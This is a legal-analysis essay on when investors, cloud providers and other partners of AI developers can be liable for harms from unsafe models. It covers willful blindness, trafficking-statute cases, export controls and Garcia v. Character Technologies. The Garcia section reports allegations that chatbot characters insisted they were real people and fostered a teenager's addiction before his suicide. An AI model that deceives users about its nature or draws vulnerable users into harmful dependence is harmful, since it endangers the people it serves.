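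The law punished only people who "knowingly" imported or possessed drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The jury convicted him. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four, in an opinion by Judge Browning.

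Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. He also worried that many drug couriers could truthfully testify that they had never looked at their load, and that traffickers would exploit this if it were a defense.

Browning took his definition of knowledge from the Model Penal Code. Under its section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he honestly believes the opposite. The drafters limited this rule to existing facts, such as a developer's failed test or a false advertisement, so it does not cover future injuries. An investor who thinks it highly probable that a model will hurt someone does not "know" this under the Code, which requires awareness that a result is practically certain. US export-control rules define knowledge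 more broadly, to include awareness that a future event is highly probable.

Anthony Kennedy, one of the four dissenters and later a Supreme Court justice, objected that the jury could have convicted Jewell without finding that he thought the car probably contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present in Mexico, and who deliberately carries it home without looking inside. He wrote that the child is innocent unless the child is aware of a high probability that the present contains drugs.

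### The copied fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a civil case about secondary liability, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a U.S. patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had an order for fryers from Sunbeam, SEB's American competitor. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed the patent and wrote a letter clearing Pentalpha's fryer.

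SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other sellers to infringe its patent. The Court held that the patent statute required Pentalpha to know that the sales were infringing, and nothing directly showed that it had known of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha disregarded a known risk. Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, rejected that standard but still ruled for SEB, because a jury could find that Pentalpha had been willfully blind. He set out two requirements:

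1. the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists;
2. the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha's chief executive held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The justices could think of no reason for him to keep the lawyer uninformed except to deny knowledge later. The lawyer's letter therefore did not protect Pentalpha, and the way the company obtained it became evidence against it. An AI investor that hires a safety consultant but withholds test results from the consultant would run the same risk.

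The test for willful blindness is meant to be harder to meet than the test for recklessness. An investor is reckless if it knows of a substantial and unjustified risk that the developer is deceiving its customers, even if it does nothing to avoid finding out. A negligent investor is unaware of the risk.

The Court did not say what counts as a "high" probability. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) draws on hundreds of recent cases and finds that judges almost never define the phrase for juries. Simons thinks the Code's drafters meant a probability above 50%, and perhaps well above it. But *Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) argues that the concept of willful ignorance also covers someone who sees a 30–40% chance and deliberately avoids checking. An investor with a 40% suspicion can't be sure whether a court would consider that high enough.

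### The closed folder

Suppose a fund is about to invest in a developer that advertises that its new model passed every safety evaluation. During due diligence, the developer tells the fund that the data room has a folder of failed safety evaluations for the same model. The fund's manager instructs the advisers not to open it. The fund invests, its money pays for the launch, and customers who relied on the advertisement suffer losses.

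To apply the first requirement, a court has to identify the fact that the fund avoided learning. Here, it is whether the developer is advertising a clean record while selling the model with its faults unrepaired. The fund already knows that some evaluations failed, but a failed evaluation is not itself a wrong, since developers run tests to find faults and may then repair them. The folder's name contradicts the advertisement, so a jury could well find that the manager thought it highly probable that the faults remained in the model being sold. The jury could not find this if the manager honestly believed that the folder held old results for faults since repaired. The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction, excludes defendants who actually believed the opposite and those who were merely careless.

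The second requirement is easy to meet here because an order to leave the folder closed is a deliberate action. A court that accepts the doctrine could therefore treat the fund as having known about the deception. The customers would still have to prove the deception itself and that the investment was substantial assistance.

If nobody mentions a folder and the fund has no other reason for suspicion, it meets neither requirement for willful blindness. A careful investor might have asked for the test results, but failing to ask is at most negligence.

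**The advisers open the folder but do not report what they found.** The fund may have actual knowledge, since its agents' knowledge usually counts as its own unless they owed someone else a duty of secrecy. If the manager told them to read the folder but never report on it, that order would be as deliberate as an order not to read it. If they kept quiet on their own initiative, the manager did not deliberately avoid learning what was in the folder, and the claim depends on whether a court attributes the advisers' knowledge to the fund. Sarch would attribute knowledge to a company whose employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant.

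**The contract bars access.** If the developer insisted on this term, the fund did not choose its ignorance, so the second requirement is not met. The fund could still be reckless if it invested despite a strong suspicion. The answer changes if the fund itself asked for the term to avoid seeing the results. The Model Penal Code has no second requirement. Read literally, it would treat the fund as knowing of a highly probable deception even if the fund had no way to check. Sarch criticizes the Code for turning some ordinary recklessness into knowledge.

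A manager who gives no order and never asks about the folder is a harder case. The U.S. Supreme Court faulted the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, which suggests that merely failing to ask is not enough. But Simons reports that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has accepted "psychological avoidance", in which a person suppresses normal curiosity by an effort of will.

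### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

Browning asserted in a single sentence that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable. In his book, Sarch tries to work out when that is true.

Sarch's opening example is the chief executive of a car company who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to raise the matter again. Sarch would judge how culpable he is by comparing him with an executive who knows about the fraud but is otherwise identical. Comparing him with just anyone who knows would not work, because a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know everything and still deserve little blame. A slightly careless accountant might deserve as much blame as she does, but it would be absurd to treat the accountant as knowing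 of the fraud for that reason.

Sarch holds that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. The executive shows too little regard in two ways. He keeps selling the cars despite his suspicion, and he breaches a duty to inform himself first. The first failure alone is only recklessness, but the two together can make him as culpable as someone who knew.

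The duty to find out has limits, because an investigation may cost too much or do harm. In one of Sarch's examples, which Simons recounts, a drug company declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deny many others a useful treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that knows its drug will harm those few. By this reasoning, the fund has little excuse for not opening a folder that its advisers could have read in an afternoon. A small investor that declines to pay for a six-month audit has a much better excuse.

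Simons mentions another argument for equal treatment, that the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even if he had known. This is plausible for a fund that has read about failed tests in earlier deals and invested anyway, but less plausible for one that has declined to invest after reading about such failures.

Kennedy attacked the equal-culpability claim again in 2011, as the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that his client will lie in court is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He wrote that the answer might depend on the person's reasons for staying ignorant. The fund might have kept the folder closed because it also owned part of a competitor and its lawyers had warned it not to read the developer's confidential data. The two requirements in *Global-Tech* make no exception for good reasons. According to Simons,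 the federal appeals courts in Boston and Atlanta seem to require a motive of avoiding liability, which would protect this fund, while the Ninth Circuit does not. Simons would at least require a culpable reason. Sarch rejects the narrower requirement that the motive be to avoid liability.

Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, accepts much of Sarch's account of what the willfully blind do wrong, but thinks that convicting them of acting "knowingly" mislabels it. In his view, a person who avoids deciding whether to break the law has not decided to break it. Child would rather legislators created a separate offense or added other states of mind to existing ones. He also thinks Sarch's duty could catch too many people. Someone who sets fire to a building without being sure that it is empty could nearly always have checked first, so he might count as knowing that people were inside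 unless he had searched every room. Similarly, an investor with doubts could nearly always ask one more question. Sarch's answer depends on what counts as a reasonable inquiry, and AI investors have no settled standard for that.

Simons considers the doctrine sound in principle but unreliable in practice. Many judges do not tell juries that recklessness is not enough. Appeals courts often find mistakes in the instructions but almost never reverse the convictions. He would narrow the doctrine or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it consistently. Other scholars would abandon it and make recklessness the standard.

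Much of this debate is about deserved punishment, which matters less when the question is who should pay for an injury. Kennedy made a similar point about patent law, which exists to promote invention rather than to punish. Culpability still matters for aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court described in *Taamneh* as "culpable participation" in a wrong. But in a claim for damages, Browning's practical argument is stronger than his moral one. If only actual knowledge counted, the fund's manager would have a good legal reason not to open the folder.

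### Do civil courts accept it?

*Global-Tech* gives claimants a good starting point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), it was the first case in which the Supreme Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge. The justices also traced the inducement claim back to aiding and abetting. But they were interpreting a patent statute, and state law would govern most claims over injuries from AI. Even in criminal cases, state courts have endorsed the doctrine less often than federal courts, and Simons notes that North Carolina rejects it.

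New York law is unsettled. According to Waxman's summary of *Krys v. Pigott* (2014), a federal appeals court held that constructive knowledge is not enough for aiding fraud or a breach of fiduciary duty under that state's law, but left open whether conscious avoidance would be. CLM's *Lawyer's Liability for Aiding and Abetting Fraud by Clients*, a law firm's review of New York cases, is more favorable to claimants, reporting that "conscious disregard" of false statements satisfies the requirement of actual knowledge. That phrase is close to the usual definition of recklessness, so a court that took it literally would require less than the Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech*.

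Claimants can still lose before trial. Victims of an alleged fraud argued that Bank of America had actively reviewed the fraudster's accounts and consciously avoided the truth. A federal court dismissed all their claims for aiding and abetting because they had not plausibly alleged actual knowledge, according to Midpage's *In re Agape Litigation*. New York's state courts can be more lenient at this stage. In *AIG Fin. Prods. Corp. v ICP Asset Mgt., LLC*, an appeals court said claimants need only allege actual knowledge in general terms, because they have not yet seen the documents that would reveal the defendant's state of mind.

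A bankruptcy judge cited the two *Global-Tech* requirements outside the context of aiding and abetting, in a 2015 decision on a suit by the trustee for Bernard Madoff's collapsed investment firm. Alexi's *What is the test for intentional blindness in criminal law* quotes the passage.

If a court rejects willful blindness, the claimant can still use the manager's order as evidence. Kennedy, who opposed the doctrine, pointed out that the facts that support it often help prove actual knowledge too. A jury could conclude that the manager kept the folder closed because he already knew what was in it. The customers should therefore argue actual knowledge first and willful blindness as an alternative.

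### The partner that was never curious

A second fund might invest in the same developer but ask only about revenue, never hear of the folder and never wonder about safety. The first fund may be liable for willful blindness, but the second would not be, although it paid less attention to the danger. A lawyer could reasonably advise investors that asking nothing about safety is less risky than asking one question and ignoring the answer.

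Judges have left this gap on purpose. The Seventh Circuit has said that the doctrine is for defendants who act like ostriches, and does not require everyone to be as inquisitive as Curious George, the monkey in the children's books. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Browning quoted, warned that any definition wider than his own narrow one would make willful blindness indistinguishable from negligence.

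It is also hard to prove whether a defendant suppressed his curiosity or never had any, because, as the Seventh Circuit has acknowledged, a court can't look into his mind. The best evidence may be a departure from habit. If a fund reads the safety files in every deal except the one at issue, a jury can ask why. A fund that has never read a safety file has a better defense than one that skipped them once, because the jury has no usual practice to compare its conduct with.

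*Beyond Willful Ignorance* (Sarch, 2017) argues that criminal law has too few tools against lawyers, accountants and other professionals who recklessly remain ignorant of their clients' frauds. It proposes treating repeated reckless ignorance as knowledge. As Child explains the proposal, a person must recklessly fail to inquire at least twice and then act despite the risk. This might cover a fund that backs a developer through four rounds of investment, suspects each time that the test results are false, and never asks. Child doubts that courts could count such failures reliably; in this example, the fund's silence might be four failures or a single continuous one.

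Even this proposal would not cover the second fund, which never suspected anything. Sarch would let courts presume that some people who culpably fail to notice a risk at all were reckless, but not that they had the knowledge usually required for an aiding and abetting claim.

In a 2015 decision, the Seventh Circuit suggested that failing to ask questions might count as avoidance if it violates a duty. It ruled for the defendant, who had smuggled money into Mexico, because he had no need to know where the money came from. An ordinary investor has no general legal duty to ask how a developer tests its models, so unless a statute or contract creates one, a court has little basis for treating the investor's failure to ask as avoidance.

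## Rules that ask what a partner should have known

A fund that never thinks about safety can usually defeat an aiding and abetting claim, because the claimant has to show what somebody at the fund knew or suspected. Congress has removed that defense in at least one field. Since 2008, victims of human trafficking have been able to sue a company that profited from a venture it should have known was breaking the law.

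At first, 18 U.S.C. section 1595 allowed trafficking victims to sue only the traffickers. It now also lets them sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" had broken the laws against trafficking and forced labor. Someone hurt by a badly tested AI model could not sue under this statute. But it shows how a law can hold companies that supply or finance a wrongdoer liable based on what they should have known, and legislators could copy its wording into an AI safety law.

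A claimant must prove four things:

1. a venture broke the trafficking law;
2. the defendant knew or should have known that it had;
3. the defendant participated in the venture;
4. the defendant knowingly benefited from participating.

Negligence is enough for the second element, whereas prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge or reckless disregard to convict someone of profiting from sex trafficking.

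### What Salesforce did for Backpage

Backpage was a classified advertising website that earned more than 99% of its revenue from adult advertisements. In 2016 a trafficker used it to sell a 13-year-old runaway, whom the courts call G.G. She and her mother later sued Salesforce, which had supplied Backpage with customer management and marketing software from 2013 until the federal government closed the site in 2018.

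The leading decision is Judge Hamilton's opinion for the Seventh Circuit in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023). The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the facts come from the family's complaint. Salesforce allegedly designed software for Backpage and consulted with it about its needs at least five times, sometimes speaking to its chief executive. When Backpage feared that the government would seize its systems, Salesforce allegedly helped it set up a copy so that it could move overseas. Backpage's revenue was $71 million in 2012 and about $346 million from January 2013 to May 2015.

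The court voted two to one to let the suit continue. Judge Hamilton thought Salesforce should have known what its customer Backpage was doing. Law enforcement officials had called Backpage the country's most notorious sex trafficking website five years before the first contract, and Salesforce's hometown newspaper published at least 400 articles about it between 2009 and 2017. Salesforce had also studied Backpage's business closely enough to tailor its help to it.

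Salesforce replied that it had no reason to know about G.G. herself. Hamilton answered that the statute does not require this, and that such a requirement would make the largest trafficking businesses the hardest to sue. Under that requirement, a taxi company could carry victims for traffickers and escape liability by making sure its drivers never saw their passengers.

But a general suspicion is not enough. Hamilton approved an earlier ruling that a hotel company's awareness of trafficking in cheap hotels generally did not give it constructive knowledge of trafficking at particular hotels. The earlier court distinguished "should have known" from "might have been able to guess." An investor that has heard only that AI developers tend to rush their tests could rely on the same distinction.

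### Tailored help and ordinary sales

The participation element protects most suppliers. Hamilton assumed that selling furniture, telephone service, pizza or standard software to a trafficker would not count as participation. Salesforce was different because it had a long relationship with Backpage, adapted its help to Backpage's needs, and worked to make the business grow. It did not have to touch the advertisements or deal with G.G.'s trafficker. To meet the benefit element, Salesforce only had to know that it was being paid.

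Section 1595 has a lower standard of knowledge than the terrorism statute in *Taamneh*, but Hamilton still read it to exclude the kind of passive, indifferent relationship that Twitter had with ISIS. On this reading, a cloud provider that rents standard computing capacity to an AI developer would probably not be a participant, but one whose engineers help the developer plan its launch and expand its business might be.

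Judge Kirsch dissented. The underlying crime concerns the trafficking of "a person," so he thought Salesforce could have constructive knowledge of a violation only if it had constructive knowledge that G.G. in particular was being trafficked. He warned that the majority had exposed to liability nearly every company that did regular, personalized business with Backpage after the public accusations began. If a court read an AI statute the same way Kirsch read this one, few injured users could win, because a partner can seldom know in advance whom a faulty model will hurt.

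Four of the Seventh Circuit's ten judges voted to rehear *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc*. Two of them, Scudder and St. Eve, still agreed that the family had a valid claim and did not need to show that Salesforce knew of a specific victim. In a dissent attached to the court's second ruling in the case (2023), Scudder objected to passages suggesting that any "continuous business relationship" with a trafficker might be enough for liability, and that a court could infer knowledge just because a supplier had repeatedly consulted the trafficker about its business.

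The trial court then applied the decision to a weaker complaint, in which the family had dropped its allegation of custom software and conceded that the original product was generic. In January 2026, Chief Judge Kendall held in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2026) that the claim could still go ahead. Answering a customer's occasional technical questions would not be participation, but Salesforce had allegedly done much more. One team spent several days working out how Backpage could find former customers for targeted marketing, and Salesforce paid another company to help install its marketing software. Employees had also discussed Backpage's legal troubles among themselves.

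Kendall rejected the argument that the family had to show Salesforce had a duty to investigate. Section 1595 is therefore easier to satisfy than willful blindness, because the claimant only has to show that a reasonable company would have recognized the violations from the information available. Kendall dismissed a second claim, under a statute that requires a criminal violation, because the family did not allege that Salesforce knew of G.G. or assisted her trafficking.

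### Sharing the risk of the venture

Courts disagree about how involved a participant must be. On August 3, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of *Mueller v. Deutsche Bank*, a section 1595 suit by the families of three Americans whom ISIS had enslaved and killed. The families accused Deutsche Bank of serving fundraisers linked to al-Qaeda and banks that ISIS controlled in Iraq. According to Cahill (2026), the law firm that defended Deutsche Bank, the court held that a participant must take part in a shared enterprise "involving risk or potential gain," and that providing services the venture needed was not enough. Deutsche Bank had supplied routine services at arm's length and had no financial interest in the venture.

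The Seventh Circuit had rejected a similar requirement, although Hamilton added that Salesforce would have met it. The difference could matter a good deal to an AI developer's partners. A bank that charges fixed interest and a cloud provider that charges standard prices would have a strong defense under *Mueller*. A venture investor would find it harder to deny an interest in the developer's risks and gains, since its return depends on them. It could still argue that a passive shareholder does not "take part" in anything. A cloud provider that owns shares in the developer, places engineers there and sells its models would have a weaker defense.

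### JPMorgan and Jeffrey Epstein

The best-known defendant under section 1595 is the bank JPMorgan, which served the financier Jeffrey Epstein from about 1998 until 2013, five years after he pleaded guilty to sex offenses. A woman he had abused sued the bank on behalf of his victims. Rakoff (2023), in *Jane Doe 1 v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft*, set out the allegations that Epstein paid his victims in cash and that JPMorgan supplied it, helped him arrange withdrawals to avoid suspicion, and delayed reports that would have alerted the authorities.

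Staff had raised the danger in writing. In 2010 the bank's risk managers discussed new allegations of child trafficking and asked whether colleagues were "still comfortable" with Epstein. The allegations led the director of anti-money-laundering compliance to ask the general counsel in January 2011 to approve the relationship again. The bank kept Epstein as a client for two more years.

Judge Rakoff let the trafficking claims proceed. In June 2023 JPMorgan agreed to pay $290 million without admitting liability, according to *JPMorgan prepared to pay $290 million in settlement with Jeffrey Epstein victims* (2023), a CNBC report reposted by Against Child Trafficking. When Rakoff approved the settlement that November, he said banks had a responsibility "that perhaps was not fully recognized in the past," as quoted in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s $290 Million Payout to Epstein Victims Wins Approval*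 (2023). Deutsche Bank, which took Epstein on as a client after JPMorgan dropped him, settled for $75 million.

These settlements show that a financier can have to pay a great deal under section 1595, but not how little it can know and still be liable. JPMorgan's own employees had allegedly written about trafficking, so the claim might have succeeded under a recklessness standard too. Two later cases are more informative about the minimum knowledge required. In January 2026 Rakoff dismissed all the claims against BNY, another bank, because the complaint did not sufficiently allege that the bank knew about Epstein's activities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bank of America settles lawsuit brought by Jeffrey Epstein accusers*. He let two claims against Bank of America continue. Banking Dive reports that he found it plausible that this bank had "turned a blind eye," and The Standard's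 *US judge says Bank of America's alleged reckless disregard supports Epstein lawsuit* adds that it had allegedly provided non-routine services. Bank of America later agreed to pay $72.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *BofA to Pay $72.5 Million to Settle Epstein Victim Lawsuit* (2026).

Although section 1595 allows claims for negligence, claimants in practice do best when they can point to warnings that reached the defendant. They have also used the section to sue Visa and lenders to MindGeek (now Aylo), the owner of Pornhub.

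### Export controls and the duty to follow up a red flag

Export law already applies to companies that supply computing power for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for some exports only if the exporter knows about a forbidden use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided them. The regulations treat "reason to know" as equivalent to "knowledge."

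This definition is easier for the government to meet than the *Global-Tech* test, because BIS does not have to show that the company took deliberate steps to stay ignorant. It is harder to meet than section 1595, because a company that had no troubling information cannot have disregarded it, even if a more curious competitor would have found some.

Under BIS's standing guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to check further. If it does see one, it must investigate and reconsider the deal in light of what it learns. If its concerns remain, it should either stop or submit the information to BIS and wait. It may not "self-blind," for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

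In May 2025, BIS applied these rules to AI in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It was concerned that advanced chips could help China and other countries under US arms embargoes to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A license may be necessary, where there is knowledge that the model will serve such a purpose, for three kinds of activity:

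- exporting chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of these countries;
- handing over chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them in this way;
- providing support or services as a US person, knowing that they may assist such training.

The last category could cover an American engineer who helps a foreign data center run a customer's training job, even if the engineer exports no chips. BIS also reminded companies that they may not proceed with a transaction if they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. That prohibition extends to financing, so lenders as well as chip sellers could breach it.

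The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, reads the policy as making it a red flag to train a model for a customer headquartered in China. The headquarters does not prove that the model has a military purpose, but the supplier must find out more, and BIS could bring a case if the supplier does not. Separate guidance issued at the same time recommends specific checks. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, suppliers should look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, because such sites can give a customer access to a great deal of training capacity. Cloud providers may also need to check the customers who rent that capacity.

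The policy statement interprets existing regulations and did not create a new offense. *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists the statement as adopted and shows no later amendment or withdrawal. The statement does not cover ordinary product safety, so a cloud provider that sees a developer's tests end early has no duty under these rules to ask why. Legislators could create that duty by making an unexplained halt in testing a red flag.

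### The UN's three categories

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law and give injured people no right to damages. They cover harm to human rights, such as the rights to life, health and privacy. They base a company's responsibility on its connection with the harm rather than setting one threshold for liability.

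| Connection | What the company should do | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm. | Stop the conduct and provide a remedy. | A buyer takes over a developer and releases a model that it knows is dangerous. |
| It contributes to the harm. | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help provide a remedy. | An investor makes its next payment depend on a launch date that leaves no time for tests. |
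| Its operations, products or services are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship. | Try to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy. | A cloud provider rents standard capacity to a developer that skips its tests. |

Banks have argued over where they belong on this scale. In January 2017 the Thun Group, an association of large banks, published a paper arguing that a bank would generally not cause or contribute to harm from its clients' operations. On that view, a bank would rarely owe the victims anything. John Ruggie, who had written the Guiding Principles, said he was "deeply troubled," according to BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. The UN human rights office also disagreed, saying that a bank can contribute to harm if its decisions influence a client in a way that makes harm more likely. BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’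 human rights responsibilities* quotes the office's example of a bank financing a project that will displace whole communities "without safeguards in place."

The same office said that a company can be directly linked to harm through a business in which it invests. Owning only a few shares therefore does not take an AI investor off the scale. According to a UN working group, most investors still need to do significantly more to meet their responsibilities. The office was writing about finance, but the third category also refers to "products or services," which would naturally include rented computing power. A cloud provider could move from the third category to the second if it pressed the developer to launch early.

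What a company knows can also affect how responsible it is. In comments published by Harvard Kennedy School, Ruggie treated contribution and direct linkage as parts of a continuum. A company's place on it depends partly on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how it responded. A cloud provider that learns of skipped tests and does nothing for a year would therefore have a greater responsibility than one that has just found out. Section 1595, by contrast, sets a single threshold, and a defendant is not liable unless it at least should have known.

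### Hindsight and excessive caution

People who know that an accident happened tend to think the warnings were obvious. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who didn't know of any flood thought one was too unlikely to justify more precautions. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take them. A jury that has heard how an AI model injured someone may likewise think the warnings in an investor's old board papers were obvious.

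Goldman (2026), in *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, makes this objection about Backpage. While Salesforce was supplying Backpage, courts consistently held that the site was not liable for other people's advertisements. The Seventh Circuit had also stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressuring credit card companies to stop serving it. Goldman, a law professor, worries that suppliers will now have to judge for themselves, with little information, whether a customer's business is legal. The safest response may be to drop any customer accused of wrongdoing. In AI, a developer that openly reports its failed tests could lose its investors and cloud contract, while a more secretive competitor keeps both.

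The court rulings that Goldman mentions did not establish that Backpage's business was lawful. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court protected Backpage under section 230, a law that prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. Still, a supplier without specialist lawyers could easily have mistaken that protection for a ruling that the business was lawful.

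Claimants also have to show what information was available at the time. JPMorgan's internal messages from 2010 and 2011 are useful evidence because nobody wrote them with hindsight. A judge can dismiss a weak claim before a jury hears about the injury, as Judge Rakoff did with the claim against BNY.

Regulators can reduce the problem further by publishing red flags in advance, as BIS does. A supplier can then compare a customer with the list, record the answers it receives, and show the record to a court years later. A red flag does not always require the supplier to end the relationship. BIS allows a supplier to resolve its concerns by investigating, and the Guiding Principles tell companies to consider their influence over a partner and whether leaving would harm people.

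These replies are weaker for AI safety than for export controls. An exporter can find out where a customer is headquartered, but engineers may reasonably disagree about whether two weeks of tests are enough for a particular model. Until there is a standard for testing, a bare "should have known" rule would leave partners guessing what a court would later think they ought to have noticed.

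## Cloud providers and technology partners: the claims against Google and Microsoft

No statute like section 1595 covers unsafe AI, so people who sue a developer's partners over a dangerous chatbot must rely mainly on ordinary tort law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go forward against Google. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent ten months talking to chatbots, died by suicide. The main defendant was Character Technologies, the small company that made the chatbots. Google had once employed the company's founders, and later rented it computers and took a financial stake in it.

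### From LaMDA to Character.AI

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the history in her *Order* (2025). She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she took the facts from Garcia's complaint.

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people are used to words coming from someone who means them. Google still encouraged the two to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets users chat with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities, and characters that users design themselves.

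The app opened on the web about a year later. In May 2023 Character Technologies agreed to use Google's cloud services, and Google received a convertible note in exchange. Around the same time the company raised $193 million and launched a mobile version. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app on April 14. She alleged that he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. He died on February 28, 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

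On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google took a non-exclusive license to the company's language model, rehired both founders and hired several other key employees. It also withdrew its convertible note.

### A claim that needs no knowledge

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services was not aiding and abetting. Conway rejected both arguments at this stage and allowed a claim that treats Google as the maker of a component.

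Under Florida law, a company that makes part of a product is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. This is strict liability, so a claimant who can prove that a partner supplied a component may not need evidence of what the partner knew.

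Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google." Conway said Google would not count as a component supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She compared this with an earlier case in which a generic drug maker copied another company's label, and the court held that the other company had not supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors.

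This part of the ruling could matter greatly to cloud providers, because Conway counted access to computing power as evidence that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. Nobody alleged that the processors were faulty. In an earlier Florida case, even designing car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation by the supplier. A provider that supplies only computers can also argue that the product contains none of its own technology. Google could not argue this as easily, because the founders had worked there.

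### Actual knowledge, proved indirectly

Conway required actual knowledge for the aiding and abetting claim, and negligence or recklessness in failing to know was not enough. She cited a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, under which a bank does not know of a fraud merely because it disregarded "red flags" such as unusual activity on a customer's account.

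A claimant can still prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, a 2014 case about a Ponzi scheme, the plaintiff alleged that one of the bank's fraud investigators had examined the fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual. The plaintiff also alleged that the bank had an internal report with many entries about those accounts. The Eleventh Circuit held that these allegations could support an inference that the bank actually knew of the scheme.

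Conway thought Garcia's case was similar. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed that LaMDA was defective, and that several Google employees had researched the dangers its models posed to users. If so, Google had done more than ignore warnings, because its own staff had investigated the danger. Conway held that a court could plausibly infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

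Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet the sale of a defective product, because the manufacturer may be liable without knowing of the defect. Conway replied that a helper can know of a defect even if the manufacturer's liability does not depend on knowing of it. The claimant therefore has to prove more about the helper's state of mind than about the developer's.

### Does knowing about LaMDA mean knowing about Character.AI?

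One weakness in the comparison with *Perlman* is that Google's researchers had examined Google's own model, LaMDA, whereas Wells Fargo's investigator had examined the wrongdoer's accounts. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that Character.AI shared LaMDA's faults, and that people at Google knew this while Google was helping the company.

Some of her allegations help connect what Google knew about LaMDA to the defect in the app. The same two engineers worked on both. Google's staff had warned that people would read too much into a model's words, and she alleged that the app was defective because it encouraged them to. Its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many insisted that they were real people. Google had also been concerned enough about LaMDA to keep it from the public.

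But a company can hold back a product without believing that every similar product is defective. It may want a wider margin of safety than the law requires, or it may have more reputation to lose than a startup. Character Technologies could also have trained its model differently or added safeguards after its founders left Google. Anyone at Google could have opened the app and seen how the characters behaved, but Florida law requires actual knowledge, not just the ability to find out.

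A company that knows its own earlier model was risky does not know that a partner's product is defective unless it also knows that the fault carried over. A message from a Google employee who had tried Character.AI and recognized the problem from LaMDA would have been much better evidence that Google knew Character.AI was defective than the LaMDA research alone.

The hypothetical developer that cut its testing from eight weeks to two raises the same issue. Suppose its cloud provider had once built a similar model, tested it for eight weeks, and shelved it because of faults that appeared in the sixth. The provider would know that two weeks of testing could miss such faults, but not that the developer's model had them. If it thought the model highly likely to have them and took steps to avoid finding out, a court that accepts willful blindness could treat it as if it knew.

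### Help before and after the death

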